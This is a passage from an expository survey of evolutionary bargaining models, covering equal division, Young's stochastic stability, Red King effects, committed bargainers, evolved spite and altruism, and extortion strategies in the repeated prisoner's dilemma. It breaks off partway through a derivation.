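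Once low offers have vanished, responders who would refuse them earn the same as those who would accept, so the share who would refuse can drift. If it drifts below a third, low offers become profitable again. In 1995 the economists John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson studied what happens when a few agents with random strategies keep entering both populations. The new proposers make some low offers, which reduce the earnings of responders who refuse them, while the new responders include some who would refuse. They found that generous offers can persist if random agents enter at a sufficiently higher rate among responders than among proposers. Even very small rates of entry can therefore determine the outcome.

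Agents who learn and form beliefs face a related problem. In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs, and her beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. Suppose every responder would accept a quarter of the prize, but every proposer believes that responders would refuse it. Proposers offer half, responders accept, and nothing contradicts the belief. Offering a quarter would expose the mistake, but a proposer who is sure of refusal expects to lose half the prize by doing so. With three or more players, a self-confirming equilibrium can produce an outcome that no Nash equilibrium allows, because two players can hold contradictory beliefs about a third and never find out which of them is wrong.

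An observer who sees only offers of half being accepted cannot tell whether most responders would reject an offer of a quarter or all of them would accept it. The two populations behave identically until someone makes a low offer.

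## Which division of the gains becomes the convention

Buyers and sellers in a market may come to expect a particular division of the gains from trade, with each side claiming what the other expects it to claim. Such a division is a convention, one of several possible equilibria, and it persists because everyone expects it. To predict which division will become the convention, theorists have compared how many starting populations lead to each one, how many mistakes would upset each one, and how quickly the two sides adapt.

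### How often random populations end up sharing equally

In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms used basins of attraction to explain why people tend to divide a windfall equally. He studied the three-claim demand game under the replicator dynamics, where a population ends up either at equal division or at the wasteful mixture of modest and greedy claims. If the starting shares of the three claims are random, about 62 per cent of populations reach equal division, according to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*. That makes equal division the more likely outcome, but only if every starting population is equally probable, and nothing in the model supports that assumption.

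Skyrms got a much stronger result by dropping the assumption that agents meet at random. Suppose like meets like a little more often than chance would have it, so that an agent with claim i meets another such agent with probability

x_i + e × (1 − x_i),

where x_i is the claim's share of the population and e measures the correlation. At e = 0.2 the wasteful mixture virtually disappears, and almost every population that starts with all three claims ends at equal division.

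A short calculation shows why so little correlation is enough. With e = 0.2, greedy agents meet each other too often, so the mixture shifts to 62.5 per cent modest and 37.5 per cent greedy, where both still earn 1/3. If a few fair agents enter, a fifth of their meetings are with each other and half are with modest agents, so they get half the cake 70 per cent of the time. They therefore earn 0.35, which is more than 1/3, and they spread. By the same calculation, fair newcomers can invade whenever e is above 1/6.

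D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why agents should tend to meet others who use the same strategy. Relatives may inherit the same strategy and also tend to meet, but Skyrms also wanted his account to cover people who choose their claims by reasoning. A reasoning agent surrounded by modest people would claim two-thirds rather than imitate them. Fair agents have a motive to seek each other out, but greedy agents do best by avoiding each other, and modest agents earn the same whoever they meet.

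D'Arms and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which each type pursued its own interest. When only fair agents sought each other out, with the same correlation of 0.2, the wasteful mixture came back. In the half-and-half mixture, a few fair newcomers would then earn 0.3, less than the 1/3 that greedy and modest agents earn. When greedy agents also avoided each other to the same degree, the basin of the wasteful mixture grew by about 67 per cent. It grew by roughly another 13 per cent when being choosy about partners lowered the payoffs of fair and greedy agents but not modest ones.

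Correlation can also arise without anyone choosing partners. In *Bargaining with neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999), agents on a grid bargain with those next to them and imitate them, and the population almost always reaches fair division, and does so quickly. Because agents copy their neighbours, those with the same claim end up side by side. *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice* (2000) uses a spatial model of this kind to answer D'Arms and colleagues. The answer works for people who copy their neighbours, but not for a reasoning agent who sees that her neighbours are modest and raises her claim. Whether nearly all starting populations lead to equal division, or only a little over half, thus depends on who meets whom and how they revise their claims.

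### Young's model of bargaining with mistakes

The economist H. Peyton Young found a way to make a prediction that does not depend on the starting population. In Young (1993), *An evolutionary model of bargaining*, the agents have no inborn claims. They form expectations from a limited record of what others have done, and occasionally they make mistakes. The model works as follows for buyers and sellers who play the demand game:

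1. One buyer and one seller meet in each round.
2. The buyer looks at a random sample of claims that sellers made in recent rounds, and the seller looks at a sample of buyers' claims.
3. Each makes the claim with the highest expected payoff, on the assumption that the sample shows how likely the other side is to make each claim.
4. With a small probability ε, an agent makes a random claim instead.
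5. The new claims go on the record and the oldest ones drop off.

If agents never made mistakes, a convention would last forever once it filled the record, because every sample would contain the same claim and the best reply would never change. Mistakes allow a population to leave any convention. If sellers mistakenly make enough unusually high claims in a short time, some buyers will draw samples full of them and lower their own claims. Sellers who see these lower claims then raise theirs on purpose, and a new convention replaces the old one.

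The population keeps moving between conventions, but some are harder to leave than others. If a move requires n mistakes close together, its probability is roughly proportional to εⁿ. When ε is tiny, requiring one or two more mistakes greatly changes how long the population spends at each convention. A convention is stochastically stable if the population spends nearly all its time there when mistakes are very rare.

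To see which convention this is, suppose a buyer and a seller divide 12 coins. Sellers are risk neutral, so they value coins at face value. Buyers are risk averse, so each additional coin is worth less to them than the one before. A buyer values x coins at √x, which makes four coins worth only twice as much as one.

Under the convention in which buyers get 4 coins and sellers 8, a buyer who keeps claiming 4 gets a value of 2, unless the seller has claimed 9, in which case she gets nothing. If she claims 3, she gets a value of √3, or about 1.73, either way. She should therefore claim 3 if more than 13.4 per cent of the claims in her sample are for 9, since 1 − √3/2 ≈ 0.134. A seller who claims 7 coins instead of 8 loses an eighth of his payoff, so he should do so if more than 12.5 per cent of the buyers in his sample claimed 5. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for neighbouring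 conventions.

| Buyers' and sellers' coins | Mistaken sellers' claims that make buyers give in | Mistaken buyers' claims that make sellers give in | Product of the two payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 18.4% | 11.1% | 15.6 |
| 4 and 8 | 13.4% | 12.5% | 16.0 |
| 5 and 7 | 10.6% | 14.3% | 15.7 |
| 6 and 6 | 8.7% | 16.7% | 14.7 |

The population leaves equal division most easily when buyers give in, which takes it to 5 coins for buyers and 7 for sellers. Buyers also give in more easily from there, which leads to 4 and 8. From 3 and 9, sellers give in more easily, which also leads to 4 and 8. If samples contain 100 claims, 11 mistakes can move the population from 5 and 7 to 4 and 8, but moving it back takes 13. The convention of 4 and 8 is therefore stochastically stable, and buyers, the risk-averse side, get a third of the coins.

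Mistakes in which people claim less than their conventional share matter little here. If the convention gives buyers 4 coins and sellers 8, a buyer would raise her claim to 11 only if about 60 per cent of the sellers in her sample had claimed a single coin.

### Why the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution

The last column of the table is largest at 4 and 8, and this is no coincidence. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If u and v are the two sides' payoffs from x and 1 − x of the prize, and both get zero without an agreement, it maximises

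u(x) × v(1 − x).

Each side's threshold for giving in is the proportion of its payoff that it would lose by accepting slightly less. When the units are small, this is approximately the size of one unit multiplied by u′/u for the first side and v′/v for the second, where u and v are their payoffs and u′ and v′ are the rates at which those payoffs rise with a larger share of the prize. If u′/u is smaller than v′/v, the first side gives in more easily and its share falls, which raises u′/u until the two ratios are equal. The product of the payoffs is then at its maximum, because moving a little of the prize from one side to the other raises one payoff by the same percentage as it lowers the other.

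Nash derived his solution from principles that a reasonable agreement should satisfy. Young's agents don't use these principles or try to maximise the product, but they end up with equal shares if the two sides have the same attitude to risk and equally large samples. The result also holds under some changes to the agents. A cleverer agent might predict the other side's best reply and respond to that. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, find that this helps the agent in some cases, but that the Nash solution remains the only long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed. Robles (2003), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, adds impatience to the model and finds that an agent's discount factor, which measures how much she values future payoffs relative to present ones, acts as a weight in the solution, so the more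 patient side gets more.

Unequal information also changes the division. Suppose both sides are risk neutral, and buyers sample 50 past claims while sellers sample 100. At an equal division, either side gives in when more than a sixth of its sample consists of higher claims, so it takes 9 mistaken claims to make a buyer give in and 17 to make a seller do so. Buyers therefore give in more often, and their share falls until both sides need the same number of mistakes, which happens when buyers get 4 coins and sellers get 8. In general, the long-run convention maximises the product of the two sides' payoffs, each raised to a power proportional to that side's sample size.

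O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, notes that when sample sizes vary within each group, the agent with the smallest sample determines how easily the group gives in. She also describes a model by Edoardo Gallo in which agents learn about past claims from their contacts in a network. The group with fewer connections gets less, for the same reason, and in an experiment with human subjects Gallo found that less connected groups did worse on average. In these models, agents with more information get more because they react less to a run of odd claims, and they need not understand the situation any better.

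### The advantage of adapting slowly

Biologists found a similar advantage in mutualisms, relationships in which two species both benefit. A fast-evolving species can usually stay ahead of its parasites and predators, an idea known as the Red Queen hypothesis. But Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King effect* that when two species cooperate, the slower-evolving one can end up with the larger share of the benefits.

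O'Connor illustrates this with a game in which each side either yields or insists. The entries are the payoffs to the player on the left.

| Own move | Partner yields | Partner insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1.5 | 1 |
| Insist | 2 | 0 |

In each of the two conventions, one species always insists and the other always yields. Insisting earns more than yielding only if fewer than a third of the other species insists. Suppose half of each species insists at the start. Insisting then earns 1 on average and yielding earns 1.25, so the share of insisters falls in both species. If one species evolves three times as fast as the other, its share falls below a third first. Insisting now earns more than yielding for the slow species, so its share of insisters starts to rise. More than a third of the slow species still insists, so the fast species' share keeps falling, until the fast species always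 yields and the slow species always insists.

Evolving faster helps a species in other starting populations. If only a tenth of each species insists, insisting earns 1.8 and yielding earns 1.45. Both species therefore insist more at first, but the fast one passes one third sooner, and the slow one then does better to yield. However, yielding is the better reply whenever more than a third of the other species insists, which is true of most starting populations, so overall the slow species' preferred convention has the larger basin of attraction.

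In general, the side that adapts faster moves sooner towards whatever reply is best at the start. Speed is therefore a disadvantage if that reply is to give way and an advantage if it is to insist. Changes to the game can reverse the effect. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* presents a five-player version in which the faster species gains. The slow species in the two-player game resembles a committed type, an agent that keeps to its demand whatever the other side does, except that the slow species does eventually change.

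### Labels that come to carry unequal shares

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young studied two groups that, unlike buyers and sellers or two species, differ only in a visible label, such as a colour. The label has no bearing on the game. Each agent remembers the last few claims that members of each group made against her. When she meets someone, she usually makes the best reply to what she remembers of that person's group, but occasionally makes a random claim.

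Suppose a blue agent remembers ten meetings with green agents, and by chance five of them claimed two-thirds, three claimed a half and two claimed a third. A claim of a half would have succeeded five times out of ten and earned her 0.25 on average, while a claim of a third would have earned her 0.33 every time. She therefore claims a third from the next green agent she meets. That agent remembers her low claim and has slightly more reason to claim two-thirds from blue agents in future. If enough agents form memories like these, all green agents end up claiming two-thirds from blue ones and all blue agents a third from green ones, even though nobody dislikes blue agents or believes that they deserve less.

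As O'Connor describes the simulations, agents within one group end up either sharing equally or in a mixture of high and low claims, much as they do under the replicator dynamics. Between groups, the population tends to be near equal division, a division favouring one group, or a division favouring the other. Labels make an unequal division workable because both parties can use them to work out who is supposed to give way. Those expectations can begin with chance events and then sustain themselves for a long time.

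If the groups are the same size and otherwise alike, each is equally likely to be the one that loses. Bruner showed in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* that a difference in size alone can make one group more likely to lose, and called this the cultural Red King effect. In a population of 18 green and 2 blue agents, about nine in ten of a blue agent's meetings are with green agents, while only about one in ten of a green agent's are with blue ones. Blue agents therefore learn how to deal with green agents much faster than green agents learn how to deal with them.

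O'Connor tested whether the effect depends on Bruner's assumptions, such as an infinite population and agents who imitate successful members of their own group. She used agents with memories, as in Axtell and colleagues' model, and ran thousands of simulations in which two groups divided ten units. Each agent could claim 5, a low amount L or the high amount 10 − L. When L was 4.5, the larger group became more likely to get the high share as its proportion of the population rose, and in some cases it became nearly certain to get it. The effect appeared for L = 3, 4 and 4.5, and reversed for L = 1 and 2.

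The first few meetings explain the reversal. If the other side makes each of the three claims a third of the time, a low claim of 4 earns 4 on average and a high claim of 6 earns only 2, so a fast learner leans towards the low claim at first. When L = 2, the low claim earns 2 and the high claim of 8 earns about 2.67, so a fast learner leans towards the high claim. However, equal division was the most common result when L = 2, so minorities gained much less from the reversal than they lost when L was high. The smaller group also had a slight advantage in a model with nine possible claims, but the larger group came out ahead when O'Connor made the agents risk averse.

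Initial hostility strengthens the effect. When L was 3 and the larger group made up 90 per cent of the population, it got the high share in about 20 per cent of simulations. That rose to about 85 per cent as O'Connor increased the chance that agents would make a high claim at their first meeting with the other group. The minority met these claims more often and adapted to them sooner. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022) finds that majorities have the advantage where conflict does a lot of harm and minorities where it does little. These models show that minority status alone could produce a disadvantage. They do not show how much of the inequality between real groups comes from it, since prejudice and differences in wealth would produce the same pattern.

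### How long the long run is

Unequal conventions between groups can last, while Young predicts that otherwise identical groups will share equally. The two results concern different lengths of time. In the three-claim game, a group that gets two-thirds lowers its claim to a half only if more than a quarter of the claims in its samples are mistaken claims of a half. Equal division is upset only if more than a third of the claims in a sample are mistaken claims of two-thirds. Equal division is therefore harder to leave and is the stochastically stable convention, but the population may take a very long time to reach it.

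Suppose agents look at the last ten claims, and 1 per cent of claims are chosen at random from the three possible ones. Three mistaken claims of a half among the last ten would make a favoured agent give in, and that happens after several hundred thousand rounds on average. If agents look at the last hundred claims, 26 such mistakes are needed, and the expected wait is more than 10^40 rounds. O'Connor runs most of her simulations without mistakes for much the same reason, since a population near one convention is very unlikely to move to another when the error rate is reasonably low.

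Using stochastic stability to make predictions involves a trade-off. When mistakes are rarer, the population spends a larger share of its time at the selected convention in the long run, but it takes longer to get there. For a population with large samples and few mistakes, the starting point and early accidents are a better guide to the next century than the Nash bargaining solution.

### What counts as a mistake

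Young's model also assumes that agents are equally prone to mistakes at every convention. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, show that if the probability of a mistake can instead vary with the state of the population, rare mistakes can select any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes.

In the example of the 12 coins, with samples of 100, nine mistakes are enough to move the population away from equal division. But suppose people are especially careful when they share equally, so that a mistake has probability ε³ at equal division and ε elsewhere. Nine mistakes at equal division are then about as improbable as 27 elsewhere. Equal division becomes the long-run convention, although the buyers are still risk averse and every agent still makes the same best replies. Norman points out in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that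 varying mistake rates can also change how long a population has to wait for its long-run convention.

In *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) argue that people in economic conflicts usually depart from a convention on purpose, for example when employers lock out workers whose demands they consider excessive. In their model, agents try a new claim only if they would benefit from the other side coming to accept it.

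This doesn't change the outcome of the demand game, because the easiest exits in the table of 12 coins already depended on sellers or buyers who asked for too much. It does matter in a contract game, where both sides get nothing unless they name the same contract. Naidu and colleagues give an example with three contracts, which pay the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. The first is the Nash solution, since 5 × 60 is the largest product. The second is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, here a third (12 of 36 and 20 of 60).

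If agents make random mistakes, the second contract is the long-run outcome. When the population is at the first contract, only about 12 per cent of the favoured side need to name the third by accident for the other side to switch to it, because the other side would get 36 instead of 5. A few accidents on the other side then move the population from the third contract to the second. These moves require agents to propose contracts that would hurt them. If agents make only self-interested proposals, the favoured side never names the third contract, and about 75 per cent of the other side would have to hold out for the second before the favoured side gave up its 60, so the first contract is the long-run outcome.

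Another possibility is that agents make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them, which economists model with the logit rule. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* shows that if agents follow this rule and deviate only in their own favour, the long-run contract gives both sides equal payoffs, even when the bargaining problem is not symmetric. Plausible assumptions about mistakes in the contract game therefore support at least three different ideas of a fair bargain.

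Models differ on whether the smaller group does worse. In the model of Naidu and colleagues, the smaller group has the advantage when both groups try out self-interested claims at the same rate. Chance fluctuations are larger in a small group, so its members are more likely to hold out at the same time in large enough numbers to make the other side give in. In most of O'Connor's simulations, the smaller group did worse because it learned faster from the larger one. Predicting which group will do better therefore requires knowing more than their relative sizes. It also requires knowing whether conventions form mainly because people adapt to the claims they meet or change mainly because groups push for better terms.

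## Why stubborn and hostile bargainers can survive

A bargainer who never adapts can do well among others who adapt. Suppose some members of a population are committed types, who demand two-thirds of the prize whatever the other side does. The rest are flexible types, who recognise committed types and settle for the remaining third, but split the prize equally with each other. Each table entry is the payoff to the player on the left.

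| Own type | Partner is committed | Partner is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0 | 2/3 |
| Flexible | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If a share x of the population is committed, a committed agent earns (2/3)(1 − x) on average, and a flexible agent earns x/3 + (1 − x)/2, which equals 1/2 − x/6. While committed agents are rare, they earn nearly 2/3 and flexible agents earn about 1/2, so commitment spreads. Committed agents then meet each other more often, and at x = 1/3 both types earn 4/9. Above that share flexible agents earn more, so the population settles at x = 1/3. One meeting in nine then fails because both agents are committed, and everyone averages 4/9 instead of the 1/2 they would earn if nobody were committed.

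For a demand of d, where d is more than half the prize, the same calculation gives a committed share of 2d − 1 and an average payoff of 2d(1 − d). If committed types demand 90 per cent, they grow to 80 per cent of the population, 64 per cent of meetings fail, and the average payoff drops to 0.18. Committed types who demand more spread further because flexible partners who yield to them get little more than they would from deadlock.

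### What keeps greed in check

The mixture at x = 1/3 lasts only if no other demands are available. A newcomer committed to demanding 90 per cent would get it from flexible partners, whom she meets two-thirds of the time, and would earn 0.6 on average. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) studied a population in which agents can commit to any demand or adapt to their opponent. When everyone knows the size of the prize, selection favours agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split.

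Agents who always claim exactly half can keep greedy agents out if there are enough of them. Suppose a share s of the population does so and everyone else is flexible. Everyone then earns 1/2. A newcomer who demands the whole prize gets it from flexible agents and gets nothing from the others, so she earns 1 − s on average, which is less than 1/2 if s is above 1/2. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, report that the only neutrally stable populations in Ellingsen's model are those in which more than half the agents always claim half and the rest are flexible. In a neutrally stable population, no rare newcomer does better than the residents, though some may do equally well.

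Flexible and fair agents earn the same, so their shares of the population can drift. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents over 50,000 periods, with a 1 per cent chance that an agent who revised her strategy would pick one at random. When all agents had fixed claims, equal division quickly became established and lasted. When agents could also be flexible, equal division held for more than 20,000 periods in a representative run, while flexible agents gradually became common. A few agents who demanded everything then appeared, multiplied, and drove out both the flexible and the fair agents. With only each other left to bargain with, their payoffs fell almost to zero. Equal division took nearly 10,000 periods to return.

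These collapses reduced average payoffs less when selection was more intense. In one set of runs, all agents revised their strategies every 50 periods by copying the most successful of k randomly chosen agents. The average payoff was about 0.30 when k was 5 and 0.46 when k was 100. Strong imitation could still destroy the equal split, but it moved the population out of deadlock much faster.

Ellingsen reaches a different conclusion when the size of the prize is sufficiently uncertain. Flexible agents then coexist with greedy committed ones, and some bargaining ends in conflict. Suppose, for example, that the prize is 12 coins half the time and 8 otherwise, and that committed agents fix their claims before they learn its size. Two agents who always claim 6 succeed only when the prize is large, so they average 3 coins. A flexible agent who meets one of them takes the remaining 6 or 2 coins,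 and averages 4. Flexibility therefore spreads, which makes always claiming 8 profitable. The population can settle with 60 per cent of agents claiming 8 and 40 per cent flexible. Everyone then averages 3.2 coins, compared with 5 if all were flexible. A newcomer with any other fixed claim would earn less, and claims above 8 would succeed only when the prize is large.

### Commitment as a way to save effort

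Flexible agents in these models can tell whom they are facing. If they could not, they would have a reason to pose as committed types themselves. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model bargainers who may be inflexible, and find that agreement comes only after a delay, because each side can hope the other will give in first. The delay disappears as the probability of inflexible types goes to zero. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran laboratory experiments based on this model, and their subjects imitated the obstinate types that the experimenters had introduced.

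Abreu and Gul assume that inflexible types exist. In *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* (2001), Abreu and Sethi ask whether selection would preserve these types if rational players' greater sophistication lowered their payoffs. They prove that no population without inflexible types is stable, however small the reduction. Intuitively, if everyone were rational and bargained in the same way, an agent who did the same thing by rote would reach the same deals without that reduction.

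Stability restricts which inflexible types can coexist, but it allows almost any amount of conflict, from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire prize. Inflexible types are most common near these two extremes. Under this model, we therefore cannot tell from a large number of stubborn bargainers in a population whether they usually reach agreement.

### Preferences that work as commitments

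An agent can also be committed because of what she cares about. The models of fair division in the previous section mostly applied selection directly to strategies, which *Egalitarianism and evolution* describes as all-or-nothing dispositions. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. Each agent has preferences, which may differ from her material interests. She chooses the action that best satisfies them, given what she expects the other side to do. The agents' actions determine their material payoffs, which in turn determine whose preferences spread.

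Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both managers care only about their own profit, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now suppose one manager is spiteful and maximises her own profit minus a third of her rival's. The rival knows this, expects her to produce more, and cuts its output. She produces 4.8 and the rival 3.6, so she earns 17.28 and the rival 12.96. The table gives the profit of the firm on the left.

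| Own manager | Rival manager is selfish | Rival manager is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16 | 12.96 |
| Spiteful | 17.28 | 13.5 |

The spiteful manager earns more than a selfish one would against either kind of rival, so spite spreads until every firm has a spiteful manager. Each firm then earns 13.5, less than the 16 each earned before.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain the advantage by separating two effects of a bias. The direct effect comes from the agent's own departure from the most profitable action, and the indirect effect comes from how others respond to her. A small bias causes little direct loss, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum, but the gain from others' response can be much larger. Suppose the manager subtracts only a tenth of her rival's profit. If the rival kept producing 4, she would produce 4.2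 and earn 15.96, a loss of 0.04. But the rival reduces its output to 3.87, and she earns 16.48.

The response can also reward kindness. In 2000 the economist Alex Possajennikov studied a family of games that includes this one. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) describe his result in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. Players choose actions a_1 and a_2, and player 1's material payoff is

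a_1 × (κ × a_2 + m − a_1),

where m is a positive constant. If κ is negative, each player's action harms the other, as a firm's output does; if κ is positive, it helps. Each player maximises her own payoff plus α times the other's. The only evolutionarily stable value of α is κ/(2 − κ). The two firms have κ = −1, which gives the weight of −1/3 in the table. With κ = 1/2 the stable weight is +1/3, and agents are altruistic, because a partner who expects generous effort makes more effort in return.

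Heifetz and colleagues also prove that selection leads a population to such preferences from any initial mix that includes every type, if types with higher payoffs always grow faster and two other conditions hold. Every pair of preference types must have a single equilibrium when they meet, and repeatedly removing types that always do worse than some other type must leave only one. The population then converges to that remaining type. Their companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), shows that in almost every game and for almost every kind of distortion, some degree of distortion benefits the agent who has it. Selection then fails to produce a population of payoff maximisers. Mistaken beliefs, such as overconfidence, can survive for the same reason.

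In *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, Cheikbossian and Peña model agents who contribute to a common project and differ in how much they care about others' payoffs. When agents imitate successful ones, the population can split into groups with different preferences, because an intermediate degree of concern may do worse than more extreme ones.

### Whether opponents can see the preference

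The spiteful manager profits from her spite only because her rival knows about it. If the rival did not know and went on producing 4, the spite would have only its direct effect. The spiteful manager would produce 4.67 and earn 15.56, less than a selfish manager would.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, examine this dependence when agents may have any preferences. If opponents cannot observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and all strict equilibria are stable. Agents may still have odd preferences, but in a stable population they behave as if maximising their material payoffs. This result partly supports the as-if argument, but it does not determine which of several equilibria a population will reach.

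Dekel and colleagues find that if opponents can observe preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. The outcome for the two spiteful firms is inefficient, since they earn 13.5 each when they could earn 18 each by producing 3. The results differ because Possajennikov's agents can only add some multiple of the other player's payoff to their own, while Dekel and colleagues allow any preferences. Newcomers can then appear who produce 4.5 against a spiteful firm, just as the residents do, but produce 3 against each other. They earn 13.5 from residents and 18 from their own kind, so they spread. The economist Arthur Robson called this strategy the secret handshake in 1990. An agent who is indifferent among all outcomes can use it, since every action is a best response for her.

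Most real cases fall between full observation and none. Heifetz and colleagues find that biases can persist even if opponents observe preferences in only some meetings. A small bias directly lowers an agent's payoff roughly in proportion to the square of the bias, but others' responses to it raise the payoff in proportion to the bias itself, so selection can favour a slight bias even when observation is occasional. Dekel and colleagues find that an arbitrarily small chance of observation may make an inefficient strict equilibrium unstable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this depends on the rare observation fully revealing the opponent's preferences. If agents instead get a signal with almost no information about their opponent, every strict equilibrium remains stable, however often the signal arrives.

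Agents also have a reason to fake a useful preference. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019), agents can sometimes deceive opponents about their own preferences. Essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable in this model, and under mild further assumptions an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from cheating on it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), agents can choose their partners, but neither purely selfish agents nor agents who maximise the pair's joint payoff are sure to prevail in every game. Selfish agents can get trapped in an inefficient equilibrium, which agents avoid if they seek out and cooperate with their own kind.

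### When sophisticated strategies are costly

A rival can also defeat spite by refusing to respond to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues add agents who commit to a fixed action, which their opponents can observe. A firm that always produces 4 doesn't cut back when it faces a spiteful manager, who earns 15.56 against it, less than a selfish manager would. But a population of spiteful managers is hard to displace, because a firm that always produces 4.5 earns the same as they do. When both kinds of agent are available, the selfish fixed action and the spiteful preference are each neutrally stable but not evolutionarily stable.

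As in Abreu and Sethi's model, a tiny cost of sophistication breaks the tie. Firms that produce 4.5 by rote earn as much as spiteful managers and save the cost of working out a best response, so they spread. Once they are common, a firm that produces 3.75 earns 14.06 against them, more than the 13.5 they earn against each other, so they can be displaced too. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the only stable strategy is to play the material game's Nash equilibrium by rote, which here means producing 4. Complexity costs therefore eliminate both spite and altruism in a single game.

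An agent who plays several games can use a single preference to choose her action in all of them, instead of storing a fixed action for each. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore simulated populations of ten agents who played two versions of Possajennikov's game. Agents were penalized for each different action they stored. Agents with preferences received this penalty only once, for storing the weight α, plus a small penalty for being rational. When the storage penalty was high enough, populations nearly always ended up with a shared preference, which was altruistic if actions mostly helped others and spiteful if they mostly harmed them.

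A minority of harsh games could make the agents hostile in general. When one game had strong negative effects (κ = −0.75) and the other had weak positive ones (κ = 0.05), the population became spiteful even if the harsh game was fairly rare. Making the harsh game more common than about one game in ten hardly changed the degree of spite. Similarly, rare but strongly cooperative games produced altruism. When nine games in ten had negative effects, the surviving preference brought total payoffs close to the lowest level in that set of simulations.

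These simulations show only that preferences can prevail, because DiGiovanni and colleagues tuned the penalty on rules of thumb until this happened. In the main runs, that penalty was 100 to 200 times the penalty on rationality, which they acknowledge may look unrealistic. They defend it by arguing that an agent develops the ability to optimise once but has to learn a new rule of thumb for every situation. They suggest that AI systems trained together by reinforcement learning might acquire such preferences too.

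Complexity costs also weaken the argument that stable outcomes must be efficient. An agent who uses the secret handshake has to recognise her own kind and treat others differently. If this has a higher complexity cost than always playing the Nash equilibrium, she cannot enter a population that always plays it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for a single game and conjecture something similar for several games.

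### Spite in small populations

Spite can also spread when nobody can observe preferences, if the population is small. The price war from the first section costs the firm that starts it 1 and its rival 3. In a population of N firms, the others therefore lose an average of 3/(N − 1). With two firms, the aggressor loses less than its rival, so it gains in relative terms. With four firms, the others lose an average of 1, the same as the aggressor, so its relative position doesn't change. With eleven firms, the others lose an average of only 0.3, so the aggressor falls behind.

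In 1988 Mark Schaffer adapted the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations, where a newcomer's effect on the residents is no longer negligible. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, one of them uses a new strategy T, and all the others use S. The newcomer always meets a user of S and earns π(T, S). Each of the others meets the newcomer with probability 1/(N − 1), so they average

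[π(S, T) + (N − 2) × π(S, S)] / (N − 1).

The last term does not depend on T. The newcomer's advantage over the others is therefore greatest when T maximises

π(T, S) − π(S, T)/(N − 1).

Selection thus favours agents who behave as if they put a weight of −1/(N − 1) on their opponent's payoff. This holds even if they feel no spite and their opponents know nothing about them. The table shows the result for the two-firm market, with pairs of firms drawn from populations of different sizes.

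| Population size N | Weight on the opponent's profit | Stable output | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 4.15 | 15.34 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 4.01 | 15.95 |
| Very large | 0 | 4 | 16 |

With only two firms, each produces so much that the price falls to zero, but a hundred firms behave almost like ordinary profit maximisers. The spite Possajennikov describes depends instead on observed preferences and would persist in a population of any size.

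The relevant N is the number of agents competing to survive or be copied, which may be far smaller than the number in the market. A manager who keeps her job only by outselling one colleague is in a population of two. The effect fades as N grows only because each harmful act hurts a single opponent. If an act reduced every rival's payoff by 3 and the aggressor's by 1, the aggressor would gain relative to them however many rivals there were.

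### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found that when the same two players repeat the game, some strategies guarantee their user a fixed multiple of her partner's gains, whatever the partner does. The table describes one of these extortion strategies.

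| Last round | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates | Change from her last move | (Her payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only she cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is her chance of cooperating now, minus 1 if she cooperated last time and minus 0 if she did not. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because how often she cooperates cannot rise or fall for ever. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it must also average zero, and therefore

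her average payoff − 1 = 3 × (partner's average payoff − 1).

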